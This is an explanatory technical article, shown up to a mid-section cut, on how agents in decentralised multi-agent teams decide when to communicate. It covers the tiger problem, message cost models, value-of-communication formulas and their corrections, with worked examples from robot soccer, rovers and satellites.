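# When Decentralised Agents Should Communicate: Triggers That Weigh Message Cost Against Coordination Loss

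## The choice between sharing information and acting alone

A decentralised team is a group of robots or software agents that work toward one goal while each observes only part of the world. They can often do better by sharing what they have seen, but messages use up resources, so at every step each agent has to choose between sending one and acting on what it already knows. The rule an agent uses to make this choice is called a communication trigger. Since about 2000, researchers have studied these rules with decision theory, which lets a designer measure the resources a message uses and the effects of poor coordination on one scale, the team's expected reward.

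The problem arose in practice for CMPack'02, a Carnegie Mellon team of four-legged Sony AIBO robots that played in the 2002 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. The robots gained wireless communication that year, as Roth (2007) describes in *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*. Until then, both attackers had searched for the ball separately and often got in each other's way. Each robot processed camera images 20 times a second, and the developers' first idea was for it to broadcast its whole world model as it changed. The model contained time-stamped estimates of the robot's own position and heading, the ball's position, and the positions of its three teammates. Receivers would keep the newest estimate of each item.

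This worked badly. Messages took 0.5 seconds on average to reach all teammates, and sometimes as long as 5. Without synchronised clocks, the robots could not reliably tell which observation was newest. Broadcasts at 20 Hz also overloaded the message buffers, and after a few minutes the robots slowed down and occasionally crashed. The developers then had each robot send its position only twice a second, and the ball's position only if it had seen the ball since its last message. Each robot also prioritised its own observations over its teammates' reports. CMPack'02 won its league's world championship, and Roth partly credits the new strategy.

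The developers had worked out those rates by hand for one game and one kind of robot. To derive a trigger for other tasks, a designer needs a model of what each agent knows and what the team could lose.

### A model of a team with partial views

Most work on this question uses the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world is in one of a set of states, and in general no agent can be sure which. Each agent picks an action, and these actions together form the joint action. The state and the joint action determine a single reward for the whole team and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own, possibly noisy, observation, but does not learn what its teammates did or saw.

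The two-agent tiger problem, which Nair and colleagues devised in 2003, is a standard small example. Two agents face two doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a treasure, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either. At each step, each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. If both listen, each independently hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.7 (in Roth's version). Opening a door resets the problem.

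An agent's history is the list of actions and observations it knows of so far. Its belief is the probability of each state, given that history. Suppose both agents listen once and agent 1 hears the tiger on the left. Its belief in "left" rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If agent 2 also heard "left" and the two pooled their histories, they would arrive at a joint belief:

P(left | both heard left) = (0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845

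If agent 2 heard "right" instead, the observations cancel and the joint belief is 0.5. Agent 1 cannot tell which case holds: there is a 58% chance that its teammate heard the same thing and a 42% chance that it did not. In problems where the state can change, the calculation has one more ingredient. For each possible new state s′, the updated joint belief is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

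Here a is the joint action, o is the combination of all agents' observations, T gives the probability of moving from s to s′, and O gives the probability of observing o in s′. The sum runs over all old states s, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Until one of the agents sends a message, neither knows what the other observed. Their common history, the part of the record that both have and know the other has, contains only the fact that both listened, so the belief it supports is still 0.5.

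### Mismatch and mistaken agreement

Coordination loss is the expected reward a team gives up because its members act without sharing what they know. The benchmark is full communication, in which agents share all observations at every step and the team plans as one agent.

Some of this loss comes from mismatches, in which agents carry out parts of different joint actions. The following table gives the team's reward in the tiger problem when the tiger is behind the left door.

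| | Agent 2 opens left | Agent 2 opens right | Agent 2 listens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 opens left** | −50 | −100 | −101 |
| **Agent 1 opens right** | −100 | +20 | +9 |
| **Agent 1 listens** | −101 | +9 | −2 |

The penalty for opening different doors is twice the penalty for both opening the tiger's door. Suppose each agent, after one observation, opens the door on the side where it did not hear the tiger. Both agents choose correctly 49% of the time, both choose wrongly 9% of the time, and they open different doors the remaining 42% of the time, so the average reward is −36.7. If they pooled their observations first, and listened again whenever these disagreed, the average would be about +4.5 before subtracting any penalty for the messages.

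Roth counts a joint action as a "coordination error" if any agent, on learning its teammates' choices, would want to change its own. For example, an agent that believes with probability 0.845 that the tiger is on the left wants to open the right door. If it learned that its teammate would listen, it would listen too, because the expected reward is 20.13 for listening together and 8.33 for opening alone. If it learned that its teammate would open the left door, its best choice would be to open that door too (−22.70 against −83.62), even though it expects to find the tiger there. These figures include discounted future reward.

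Agents can also choose the same joint action and still do badly. Suppose two agents have shared a pair of "left" observations, so their common history puts the tiger on the left with probability 0.845. They listen once more, each privately hears "right", and neither sends a message. The four observations now cancel out, but neither agent knows this because each has only three of them. The next table compares the expected immediate rewards.

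| Joint action | On the common history (0.845 left) | On the joint belief (0.5 left) |
|---|---|---|
| Both open right | +9.1 | −15 |
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open left | −39.1 | −15 |

If the agents rely on the common history, they both open the right door. Their actions match, but pooled information would have ruled this action out, and the team's expected reward is 13 points lower than if they had listened. The team can suffer the same kind of loss by being too cautious. If both agents hear "left" in the first round and neither reports it, the common history still favours listening (−2), while the pooled observations favour opening the right door (+9.1).

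Without messages, a designer can reduce one of these losses only at the risk of increasing the other. Agents that act only on their common history and break ties the same way always select the same joint action, but they ignore their private observations. Using those observations risks a mismatch. Roth ruled out coordination errors and accepted that the resulting behaviour might not be optimal. More recently, *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) addressed both problems with a method that lets agents with different beliefs compute a consistent sequence of joint actions. The method also estimates a probability distribution over the performance gap between full and partial information, which a designer could use to decide when a message is needed.

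### What a message costs

The soccer robots' messages caused congestion and used processing power. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents*, add that messages use bandwidth, take computation to compose, and risk revealing information to competitors. One of their examples is a group of Mars rovers that must complete a set of experiments and then meet, all on limited battery life. Any energy they use for radio messages is unavailable for driving or experiments. In the model of *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), which concerns agents that act in a physical environment, every message takes time that the sender could have used for physical action, and it arrives one step late.

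The most common way to model these costs is a fixed fee per message. A long message then costs no more than a short one, so an agent that decides to communicate may as well send everything it has not yet shared. A fee for each observation sent gives the agent a reason to be selective about what it shares.

Alternatively, the designer can set a budget. Roth considers a limit of k observations per message, with at least n steps between messages. *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) uses a separate budget for each link between a sender and a receiver. Prices and budgets can also be combined, as in *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026), where the objective is to minimise

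E[ T + η × (total channel uses) ]

subject to a limit on channel use in each time slot. T is the time needed to finish the task and η is the price of one channel use. Under such a scheme the form of a message matters a great deal. An English status report in that system takes about 1,480 bits, while a message that confirms the location of a survivor takes 18.

In a third approach, sending a message takes up a turn, so an agent cannot also act in that step. Emery-Montemerlo named this OR-communication. In AND-communication, an agent can do both in the same step.

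Whether agents should communicate depends partly on how messages are charged. In the last tiger example, pooling the observations would save the team 13 points. If the exchange carries a fee, and the agents consider only the current step, it is worthwhile when the fee is less than 13 points. If the agents have a message budget, they must also consider whether they will need the message more later. If communicating takes a turn, the team gives up what it could have earned in that step, which may be especially high near a deadline.

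### Messages as explicit decisions

Earlier theoretical work on decentralised control usually assumed a fixed pattern of information, for example that every agent learns the global state after a set delay. In *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*, Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein (2000) instead let agents decide whether to communicate. They divided each step into a communication stage and an action stage, and attached a cost to messages. In their model, an agent can "tell" a teammate its own local state, "query" a teammate for its state, or "sync", after which both know the global state.

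In an example from Xuan and colleagues, two robots start in opposite corners of a 4-by-4 grid and try to meet before a deadline. Each knows only its own position, and their moves sometimes fail. Even on this small grid, there were too many possible histories to compute an optimal policy, so Xuan and colleagues studied two simple rules. Under "no news is good news", the robots agree on a meeting place and stay silent unless one of them goes off course. If one does, they share their positions and choose a new place. Under "silent commitment", they never communicate, and a robot that goes off course keeps trying to reach the original place in time.

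Two more general models soon followed. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, introduced the COM-MTDP. It adds a set of possible messages to the team's decision problem and splits the reward into two parts:

R(s, a, σ) = R_A(s, a) + R_Σ(s, σ), with R_Σ(s, σ) ≤ 0

The first part depends on the state s and the joint action a, and the second is the penalty for the messages σ. Since the second part is never positive, a message can help only by changing the receivers' beliefs and therefore their later actions. Each agent updates its belief twice per step, first after its observation and again after the messages arrive.

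Pynadath and Tambe were responding to theories of teamwork that required agents to establish mutual belief at key moments but did not account for the cost of doing so. They used the model to re-examine STEAM, a teamwork system that already weighed communication costs to some extent. They traced one case of poor performance, which earlier work had treated as an anomaly, to STEAM's general tendency to communicate too much across a significant range of task types.

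Goldman and Zilberstein presented the Dec-POMDP-Com in *Optimizing Information Exchange in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2003). It extends the Dec-POMDP with an alphabet of messages and a function that assigns a cost to each. Silence is a "null message" with a cost of zero. An agent's policy has one part that selects actions and another that selects messages, and both depend on the agent's observations and the messages it has received. If agents remember everything, the Dec-POMDP-Com and the COM-MTDP are equivalent.

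Both models assume the designer can list the possible messages in advance, which Roth considers impractical in many domains. If an agent may report any sequence of observations, the list grows exponentially with time. With two possible observations per step, there are more than a million sequences after 20 steps.

A further limitation is that the communication channel does not depend on what the agents do. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) relax this assumption in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, where actions and states can affect when agents can next communicate, as when aircraft and boats on a medical evacuation face disrupted communications. They prove that the Dec-POMDP, the Dec-POMDP-Com, full communication and fixed delays are all special cases of their model.

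### Why the best rule is hard to compute

Ideally, a designer would compute the best policy for actions and messages together, but complexity theory suggests that this is rarely feasible. Pynadath and Tambe studied how hard it is to determine whether any policy achieves at least a given reward over a finite number of steps. The difficulty depends on how much sending messages reduces the reward and on what the agents can observe.

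| | Each agent sees the full state | Pooled observations reveal the state | Pooled observations leave doubt | No useful observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| **Priced messages** | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| **Free messages** | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

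Problems in P can be solved in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, but may take far longer to solve. NEXP-complete problems are much harder, and Goldman and Zilberstein (2008), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, note the general belief that solving them optimally takes double-exponential time.

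When messages are free, sharing everything is at least as good as any other communication policy, because agents can ignore the extra information and act as they would have without it. Once all agents have the same history, the team is equivalent to a single agent with a partial view of the world, whose planning problem is PSPACE-complete. In the tiger problem, that agent could summarise everything it had heard in one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left.

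Separate agents have no such summary, because each must allow for everything its teammate might have heard and might do in response. Over four steps of the tiger problem, an agent's plan must specify an action for each of 15 possible observation sequences (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). With three actions available, each agent has 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible plans, which makes about 206 trillion pairs. With a fifth step, each agent has more than 600 trillion plans.

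Allowing agents to communicate at a cost does not remove this difficulty in the worst case. The cost might be so high that the agents never communicate, so any general method for costly messages must also be able to solve the problem without messages.

Problems are easier to solve when each agent's actions and observations concern only its own part of the world and the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state, as with the two robots on the grid. Goldman and Zilberstein showed that such problems are NP-complete without messages and remain in NP with them. If every message also costs the same, an agent never needs to send more than its latest observation, so the only question is when to send it.

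For the general case, Roth proposed dividing the work between planning and execution. The designer first computes a plan as if communication were free, which is the easier PSPACE problem. During execution, the agents decide whether they need to send a message to carry out that plan. Each agent has to consider only the observations it has made, rather than every message it might want to send, but the resulting decisions may not be optimal. Recent systems make similar compromises. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* sets out the full optimisation problem, but its agents use a myopic (short-sighted) comparison of value and cost instead of solving it.

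## Working out whether a message is worth its cost

The simplest way to decide whether to send a message is to assume the current step is the only chance to communicate, and to compare the message's cost with what the team would gain. The idea comes from single-agent decision theory, where the value of information is how much learning it is expected to improve the best available plan. *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 2001) applied this to messages, defining a message's value as the sender's expected utility after sending it minus the expected utility before.

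In one example, two robots can gather information from two observation points, worth 2 and 4. Robot 1's utility is the total value of what the pair observes minus its own travel cost, which is 1 to the first point and 2 to the second. Trees probably block robot 2's view of the more valuable point, so robot 1 estimates only a 10% chance that robot 2 knows about it. If robot 1 sends no message, its best option is to go there itself, which has an expected utility of 2. If it tells robot 2 about the point, robot 2 will go there and robot 1 can observe from the other one. The utility is then 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, so the message is worth 3.

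If the message arrives only with probability q, its value is 3.6q − 0.6, or zero when q is below 1/6. Over an unreliable channel, a truthful message can even have a negative value before subtracting the message cost. In a variant of the example, robot 1 considers acknowledging a message from robot 2. If the acknowledgement is more likely to fail than to arrive, robot 1 becomes less sure of what robot 2 will do, and its best plan gets worse.

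### The value-of-communication formula

Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, worked out how to calculate whether a message is worth its cost for a team with a shared reward, and examined where the calculation fails. Their simplified model assumes that each agent works on its own local problem, fully observes its own local state, and cannot affect its teammates' states or observations. Only the reward, which depends on all the agents' states together, connects their problems. If any agent decides to communicate, every agent broadcasts its local state, as in the "sync" message of Xuan and colleagues. The team incurs a fixed cost C for this exchange, even if several agents request it at once.

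Between exchanges, the agents follow the best plan for a team that will never communicate again. After an exchange they all know the global state, and they switch to the best such plan from there. For two agents, i and j, the value of communication from agent i's perspective is

VoC = Σ P(s_j | s_j⁰, t, π_j⁰) × [V*(s_i, s_j) − C − V(s_i, s_j)]

The sum runs over every state s_j that agent j might be in. Agent i knows its own state (s_i), agent j's state at the last exchange (s_j⁰), the number of steps since then (t), and the plan agent j has been following (π_j⁰). It runs that plan forward t steps to get P, the probability that agent j is now in s_j. V is the team's expected future reward if the agents are in s_i and s_j and keep their current plans. V* is the expected reward if they exchange states and adopt the best new plans. Agent i communicates when VoC is positive.

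Agents can ignore extra information, so V* is never less than V. An agent can therefore stop adding up terms as soon as the expected gain exceeds C. Finding V* takes the most computation because it requires a new plan for each combination of states. The time this takes grows polynomially with the number of local states but exponentially with the number of agents. Becker and colleagues do this planning centrally, before the agents start. During execution, each agent needs only its own state and the record of the last exchange.

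### From the formula to a confidence threshold

When there are only two possible outcomes, the formula reduces to a rule about confidence. Suppose an agent's current plan is right with probability p. If it is right, a message changes nothing and V* − V = 0. If it is wrong, the error costs the team L, and a message would prevent it, so V* − V = L. Then

VoC = p × (0 − C) + (1 − p) × (L − C) = (1 − p) × L − C

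The agent should communicate when (1 − p) × L > C, which is the same as

p < 1 − C/L

For example, if the message cost C is 2 and the loss L from an error is 10, the confidence threshold is 0.8. An agent that is 70% sure of its plan expects to lose 3 by staying silent, so sending a message gains the team 3 − 2 = 1. An agent that is 90% sure expects to lose only 1, so a message would leave the team worse off by 1. If C is at least as large as L, the agent should stay silent however unsure it is.

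STEAM, the teamwork system that Pynadath and Tambe later found to communicate too much, uses an early version of the rule. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) considers an agent that learns a fact that should end the team's current activity. The agent tells its teammates if τ × C_mt > C_c, where τ is the probability that they do not already know the fact, C_mt is the penalty for miscoordination and C_c is the cost of the message. These three terms correspond to 1 − p, L and C in the notation above.

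Tambe's helicopter pilots do not tell each other when they reach a waypoint in good visibility, but they do report enemy tanks on the route. Their teammates probably know already in both situations, but the loss if they don't is greater with the tanks. The following table uses made-up numbers and a message cost of 2.

| | Probability that teammates know (p) | Loss if they do not (L) | Expected loss from silence | Threshold (1 − C/L) | Better choice |
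|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waypoint reached** | 0.9 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Stay silent |
| **Enemy tank on route** | 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 0.98 | Communicate |

With one fixed threshold for p, pilots must treat these two cases alike. If the threshold is above 0.9, they report both and waste 1.5 points on each waypoint report, and if it is 0.9 or below, they report neither and the team gives up 8 points for each tank. A fixed threshold works well only if errors do roughly the same harm each time, and this also applies to thresholds on an agent's confidence in the best joint action.

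Tambe also considered a sender that is unsure whether what it has seen matters. A pilot might see a tank that may or may not threaten the mission, and a false alarm would make the team abandon a good route. If δ is the probability that the threat is real and C_n is the cost of a false alarm, the pilot should tell the team to abandon the route only if

δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n

With the numbers from the table, an even chance that the threat is real and a false-alarm cost of 10, the left side is 5 and the right side is 7. Tambe therefore added a weaker message that warns only of a possible threat. It has a smaller benefit but no false-alarm cost.

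### How the simple rule can overpay

The simple rule can perform badly even if an agent knows all the relevant probabilities and rewards. In an example from Becker and colleagues, two rovers each visit two sites and collect one sample at each. Rover 1's first site contains a sample of type A or type B, with equal probability, and its second contains a C. Rover 2 collects a C at its first site, then chooses between site 2, which has an A, and site 3, which has a B. The team earns 10 if both rovers collect an A or both collect a B, plus 1 for each C. The rovers can communicate after their first samples, before rover 2 chooses.

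Unless it learns otherwise, rover 2 goes to site 2. The team then earns 12 if rover 1 found an A and 2 if it found a B, so the team's expected reward without a message is 7.

Rover 1 knows which sample it has. If it found an A, a message would change nothing. If it found a B, a message would send rover 2 to site 3 instead and raise the reward from 2 to 12:

VoC for rover 1 after a B = (12 − 2) − C = 10 − C

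Rover 2 does not know what rover 1 found, so it averages over the two cases:

VoC for rover 2 = 0.5 × (12 − 12) + 0.5 × (12 − 2) − C = 5 − C

The threshold rule gives the same answer. Rover 2's plan is right with probability 0.5 and an error costs 10, so it should communicate if 0.5 < 1 − C/10, which is true when C is below 5.

At any such message cost, rover 2 always starts an exchange. The team always collects a matching pair but incurs C every time, so its expected reward is 12 − C. It would do better if only rover 1 decided whether to communicate, because rover 1 needs to send a message only after finding a B. The team would still always collect a matching pair but would incur C only half the time, for an expected reward of 12 − C/2.

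| Cost of an exchange (C) | Simple rule | Best joint rule | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| 4.9 | 7.1 | 9.55 | 7 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

When the message cost C is just below 5, the simple rule is barely better than never communicating. At C = 5, its value jumps from about 7 to 9.5. A good rule's value should not rise with message cost, because a team can always behave at a lower cost as it would at a higher one and incur less total cost.

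The jump occurs because rover 2 calculates as if rover 1 will never send a message. It credits its own message with the 10 points that the team gains when rover 1 has a B, but rover 1 would start the exchange anyway in that case. Rover 2's message therefore adds nothing when rover 1 has a B and wastes C when rover 1 has an A. The message is really worth −C/2, but rover 2 values it at 5 − C and so stops sending it only when C reaches 5.

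### Allowing for the other agent's messages

Becker and colleagues illustrate this error with a couple cooking a meal. Alice goes to the shop for ingredients while Bob starts cooking. If Bob used the simple rule, he would keep calling to check whether her car had broken down or the shop had run out. He does not need to, because he knows she would call if something went wrong.

An agent can therefore learn from a teammate's silence. In the rover example, rover 2 initially gives A and B equal probabilities. If rover 1 always reports a B and no message arrives, rover 2 can conclude that rover 1 has an A. "No news is good news", the rule that Xuan and colleagues studied, depends on the same inference. In the formula, an agent should remove from P every state in which its teammate would already have communicated, and every state that can be reached only through one of those.

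The inference is this strong only if messages always arrive, as they do in the model. If a report of a B gets through 90% of the time, then after hearing nothing, rover 2 should give A a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.91. Its expected loss from going to site 2 is then about 0.9 rather than zero.

The simple rule also goes wrong when the agents decide at the same time, because both can count the same gain. To show this, Becker and colleagues set out the possible states of the two agents in a table. Each entry is the value of communicating in that pair of states, after subtracting C, multiplied by the pair's probability. Carlin (2012), in *Decision-Theoretic Meta-reasoning in Partially Observable and Decentralized Settings*, gives the same example:

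| | Agent 2 in state 1 | Agent 2 in state 2 | Agent 2 in state 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 in state 1** | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **Agent 1 in state 2** | 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 in state 3** | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| **Column total** | 1 | −2 | −1 | |

Agent 1 knows its row and agent 2 knows its column. Under the simple rule, each agent communicates if the total of its row or column is positive, so agent 1 communicates in state 2 and agent 2 in state 1. They therefore exchange information in every cell of the second row and the first column, for a total of 4 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than never communicating. Both agents count the 4 in their totals, but the team gains it only once. If agent 2 always stays silent, the value is 2, and no other joint rule does better.

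In Becker and colleagues' Model approach, the designer chooses both agents' rules together to maximise the total of the cells in which an exchange occurs. Checking every combination of rules takes exponential time, because the number of combinations grows from 64 when each agent has three states to about a trillion when each has 20. A faster method holds one agent's rule fixed, finds the best rule for the other, and alternates until neither rule changes.

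This procedure stops at a pair of rules that neither agent can improve alone, but a better pair may exist. Suppose both agents in the table start silent. If agent 1 chooses first, it decides to communicate in state 2, agent 2 then has no reason to communicate, and the value is 2. If agent 2 chooses first, it decides to communicate in state 1. The remaining entries in agent 1's second row are then both −1, so agent 1 stays silent and the procedure stops at a value of 1.

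### Allowing for the chance to wait

The simple rule also ignores the possibility of communicating later. An agent that sees a positive VoC sends its message immediately, even if it could send a more useful one at the next step for the same price. Becker and colleagues' Delay approach adds a second calculation:

VoC_delay = Σ P(s_i′ | s_i, π_i⁰) × max(0, VoC(s_i′, t + 1))

For each state s_i′ that agent i might reach next, VoC_delay takes the value of communicating there, or zero if the agent would stay silent. The agent communicates now only if VoC is positive and greater than VoC_delay. If it waits, it repeats the comparison at the next step, so it may delay the message several times.

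In another rover example, each rover visits three sites. Rover 1's first site has an A or a C, and Rover 2's second site has a B or a C, with equal probability in both cases. Each rover's other site before the last step has a C. At the last step, each rover can try to match its teammate's uncertain sample or collect a certain C. A matching pair is again worth 10 and each C is worth 1. If the rovers never communicate, they both try for the match and earn 13 on average. With full information they would earn 14 on average, because a rover whose teammate had found a C would collect another C instead.

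Suppose an exchange costs between 0.5 and 1. Under the simple rule, rover 1 reports a C after the first step, and rover 2 reports one after the second. Each does so half the time, so the team pays for one exchange on average and earns 14 − C. Under the Delay approach, rover 1 compares the value of reporting its C now, 1 − C, with the value of waiting, 1.5 − C. By waiting, it can also learn what rover 2 found in the same exchange, before either of them has to make its final choice. The team then pays only once if either or both rovers have a C. This happens 75% of the time, so the team earns 14 − 0.75C. (Becker and colleagues give a figure of 0.5 for communication here, but the probabilities in their example imply 0.75.)

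When the message cost is above 1, waiting no longer helps, because both rules already delay all communication until after the second step. The remaining problem is that both rovers are willing to start an exchange. At C = 1.4, the team earns 14 − 0.75 × 1.4 = 12.95, slightly less than it would without communicating. Under the Model approach, only one rover ever reports a C. The team misses some opportunities, but it incurs the message cost only half the time and earns 13.05. A designer therefore needs both corrections.

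### Looking several steps ahead

Becker and colleagues combined them in a method called Model-Lookahead. It calculates the value of staying silent now if the team can communicate during the next h steps but not afterwards:

V_h(s) = Σ over s′ in Comm: P(s′ | s) × [R(s′) + V*_{h−1}(s′) − C]
  + Σ over all other s′: P(s′ | s) × [R(s′) + V_{h−1}(s′)]

Here s is the pair of current states, s′ is a possible next pair and R is the reward. Comm is the set of pairs in which the agents will communicate. The designer finds Comm with the same kind of table as before, but each entry now includes the value of later opportunities to communicate. When h is zero, only the Model correction remains.

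The method was tested on a simulated pair of Mars rovers over six steps. Each rover had eight units of energy. Moving to another site used one unit, as did a quick analysis to identify the class of data there. A detailed analysis, which collects the data, used two. The team earned 10 for jointly collecting data from one of four valuable classes, and 1 for data from a fifth class. With a lookahead of two steps, the team earned clearly more than under the simple rule, and its reward fell smoothly as message cost rose.

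The simple rule took about 11 seconds to compute for this problem, and the combined method with no lookahead took 50% longer. In the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps considered. Here it grew exponentially at first, but levelled off as the lookahead approached the full length of the task.

In a second test, two satellites, each with 289 possible states, scanned four locations over eight steps. Scan times were uncertain. The team earned 20 if both satellites scanned the second location at exactly the fifth step, and each satellite earned between 0.5 and 10 for scanning a location by itself. The first satellite had to choose between waiting for the joint scan and completing as many of its own scans as possible. The better choice depended on when the second satellite would finish its first scan. Under the simple rule, the first satellite asked too often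 because it ignored the other satellite's communication rule and the option of asking later. Model-Lookahead did better at every message cost except zero and those at which communicating was never worthwhile.

Even if the lookahead covers the whole task, the result may not be optimal, because the method improves only the timing of messages. The agents still act on plans that assume they will never communicate again. Such plans may avoid opportunities that are worthwhile only with close coordination. For example, a rover might never approach a site that needs two rovers to arrive together, even though a low-cost message on the way would make this easy.

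The results also depend on the assumptions about messages and independence. If agents could send part of their state at a lower cost, the best policy might include messages that do not synchronise everyone. If one agent's actions affected another's observations, the agents would communicate implicitly. For example, if a robot fails to move forward, its wheels may be spinning or a teammate may be in its way, so the robot learns something from the failure about where the teammate is. The formula does not account for such evidence.

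### Agents that cannot fully observe their own state

In the tiger problem, neither agent knows the state even after they have pooled everything they heard. Carlin and Zilberstein (2009), in *Myopic and Non-myopic Communication under Partial Observability*, extended the calculation to such problems, and Carlin's dissertation sets out the method in detail. An agent now has to consider each possible state of the world together with each history its teammate might have:

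VoC = Σ P(s, h_j | h_i) × [V*(s) − C − V(s)]

The agent's own history is h_i and its teammate's is h_j. V is the value, in state s, of continuing with the plans that the two histories lead to. V* is the value, in the same state, of the plan the agents would choose after pooling their histories. They would choose that plan based on their joint belief, so it may be wrong for the actual state.

The version of the tiger problem described earlier, in which an agent hears correctly with probability 0.7, illustrates the calculation. Suppose both agents have listened once, agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left, and they plan to listen again if they don't communicate. If they pool their observations, they will open the right-hand door if both heard "left" and listen again if they disagree. Counting only the next reward, agent 1 has four cases to consider.

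| Tiger's true position | Agent 2 heard | Probability | Reward after an exchange | Reward in silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.49 | +20 | −2 |
| Right | Left | 0.09 | −50 | −2 |
| Left | Right | 0.21 | −2 | −2 |
| Right | Right | 0.21 | −2 | −2 |

The expected reward is 4.46 after an exchange and −2 without one, so VoC is 6.46 − C. In the second case, communicating leaves the team 48 points worse off because the agents agree on the wrong door. This could not happen in Becker and colleagues' model, where an exchange reveals the true state. Because communicating can now reduce the reward, a later term may be negative, so an agent can no longer stop adding terms once the running total exceeds C.

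The number of possible histories can grow exponentially, so Carlin and Zilberstein have each agent keep a compact list of possibilities. Each possibility consists of a state, the rest of the teammate's plan and a probability. After every step, the agent updates the list using its own action and observation. If two histories lead to the same state and leave the teammate with the same remaining plan, the agent merges them, since the difference no longer matters. It can also drop very unlikely possibilities. Carlin proved that the probabilities are exact if the agent drops none.

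The earlier corrections also apply here. When its teammate stays silent, an agent rules out the histories after which that teammate would have communicated. It chooses the agents' rules together, using a table with histories in place of states. It also compares the value of an exchange now with the value of an exchange at the next step.

Carlin compared this method with never communicating and with communicating at regular intervals, using whichever interval worked best for each problem and price. These are the average results for ten steps of the tiger problem:

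| Cost of an exchange | Never communicating | Best regular interval | Value of communication | Average exchanges with this method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 10 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 12.9 | 22.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 0.72 |

At a communication cost of 5, the value-of-communication method scored far higher than the best regular schedule because the agents could communicate when it was likely to help. Without the corrections for teammates' messages and for waiting, scores were about 10% lower at costs of 5 and 10.

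The advantage was smaller in a problem where two agents push boxes. Over five steps, the method scored 64.9 with a message cost of 15, against 64.3 for the best regular schedule, and 64.1 against 60.3 with a message cost of 30. Planning before the runs took 4,300 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for the tiger problem, but each run then took less than half a second.

### How accurate the estimate needs to be

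Many teams could not afford such detailed calculations at every step, but a rough estimate may be enough. Under the myopic rule in *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams*, agents send a message only if

V > λ × c*

where V is the message's estimated value, λ is the price of one channel use and c* is the expected number of channel uses needed to deliver the message successfully. The cost therefore includes failed attempts. If one attempt takes 18 channel uses and succeeds 60% of the time, delivery takes 30 on average.

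An error in V matters only if the message's true value is close to its delivery cost. For example, if delivery costs 2 and estimates may be wrong by a factor of up to two, the agent can make the wrong decision only about messages worth between 1 and 4. In simulated search-and-rescue missions, carefully tuned regular schedules needed 1.2 to 8.5 times as many uplink channel uses as the rule to meet the same targets. The saving remained significant in 20 of 24 tests with approximate values, some of which were typically wrong by a factor of seven. The rule could lose its advantage when estimates ignored what a message contained, and regular reporting did as well or better when the channel had plenty of capacity.

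The same experiments also tested an estimate that modelled how each teammate would react to the message. It led to significantly faster searches in only one of 15 comparisons with simpler estimates, which were based on a message's length or the age of its contents. Teammates' communication rules can still matter. In the first rover example, each agent's figures were correct if the other stayed silent, yet the team incurred unnecessary message costs. The search-and-rescue agents are probably less prone to this error, because each reports only its own findings and plans, and a coordinator regularly broadcasts what the team already knows.

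## Speaking when private observations would change the team's action

The value-of-communication methods described so far start from plans for a team that will never communicate again. Roth, Simmons and Veloso (2005), in *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions*, instead planned as if communication were free. During execution, each agent communicates only if the observations it has not shared would change what the team does. The method became known as Dec-Comm, though Roth calls it ACE-PJB-COMM (avoiding coordination errors by reasoning about possible joint beliefs) in the 2007 thesis.

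The plan assigns a joint action to every joint belief. In the two-agent tiger problem, it uses only three of the nine joint actions: both agents listen, both open the left door, or both open the right door. The other six are never the best choice. To follow the plan exactly, the agents would have to know the joint belief, which requires knowing each other's observations. Without messages, they need a substitute for the joint belief that every agent can compute for itself.

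### The tree of possible joint beliefs

The substitute is a list of all the joint beliefs the team might hold if it pooled its observations. The list has the form of a tree. Its root is the belief that all the agents share at the start, which in the tiger problem is 0.5 for each door. After each joint action, every leaf grows one branch for each combination of observations the agents might have made. A new leaf records that sequence of observations, the joint belief it leads to and its probability. After both agents have listened once, the tree has four leaves:

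| Agent 1 heard | Agent 2 heard | Probability | Joint belief in "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.29 | 0.845 |
| Left | Right | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Right | Left | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Right | Right | 0.29 | 0.155 |

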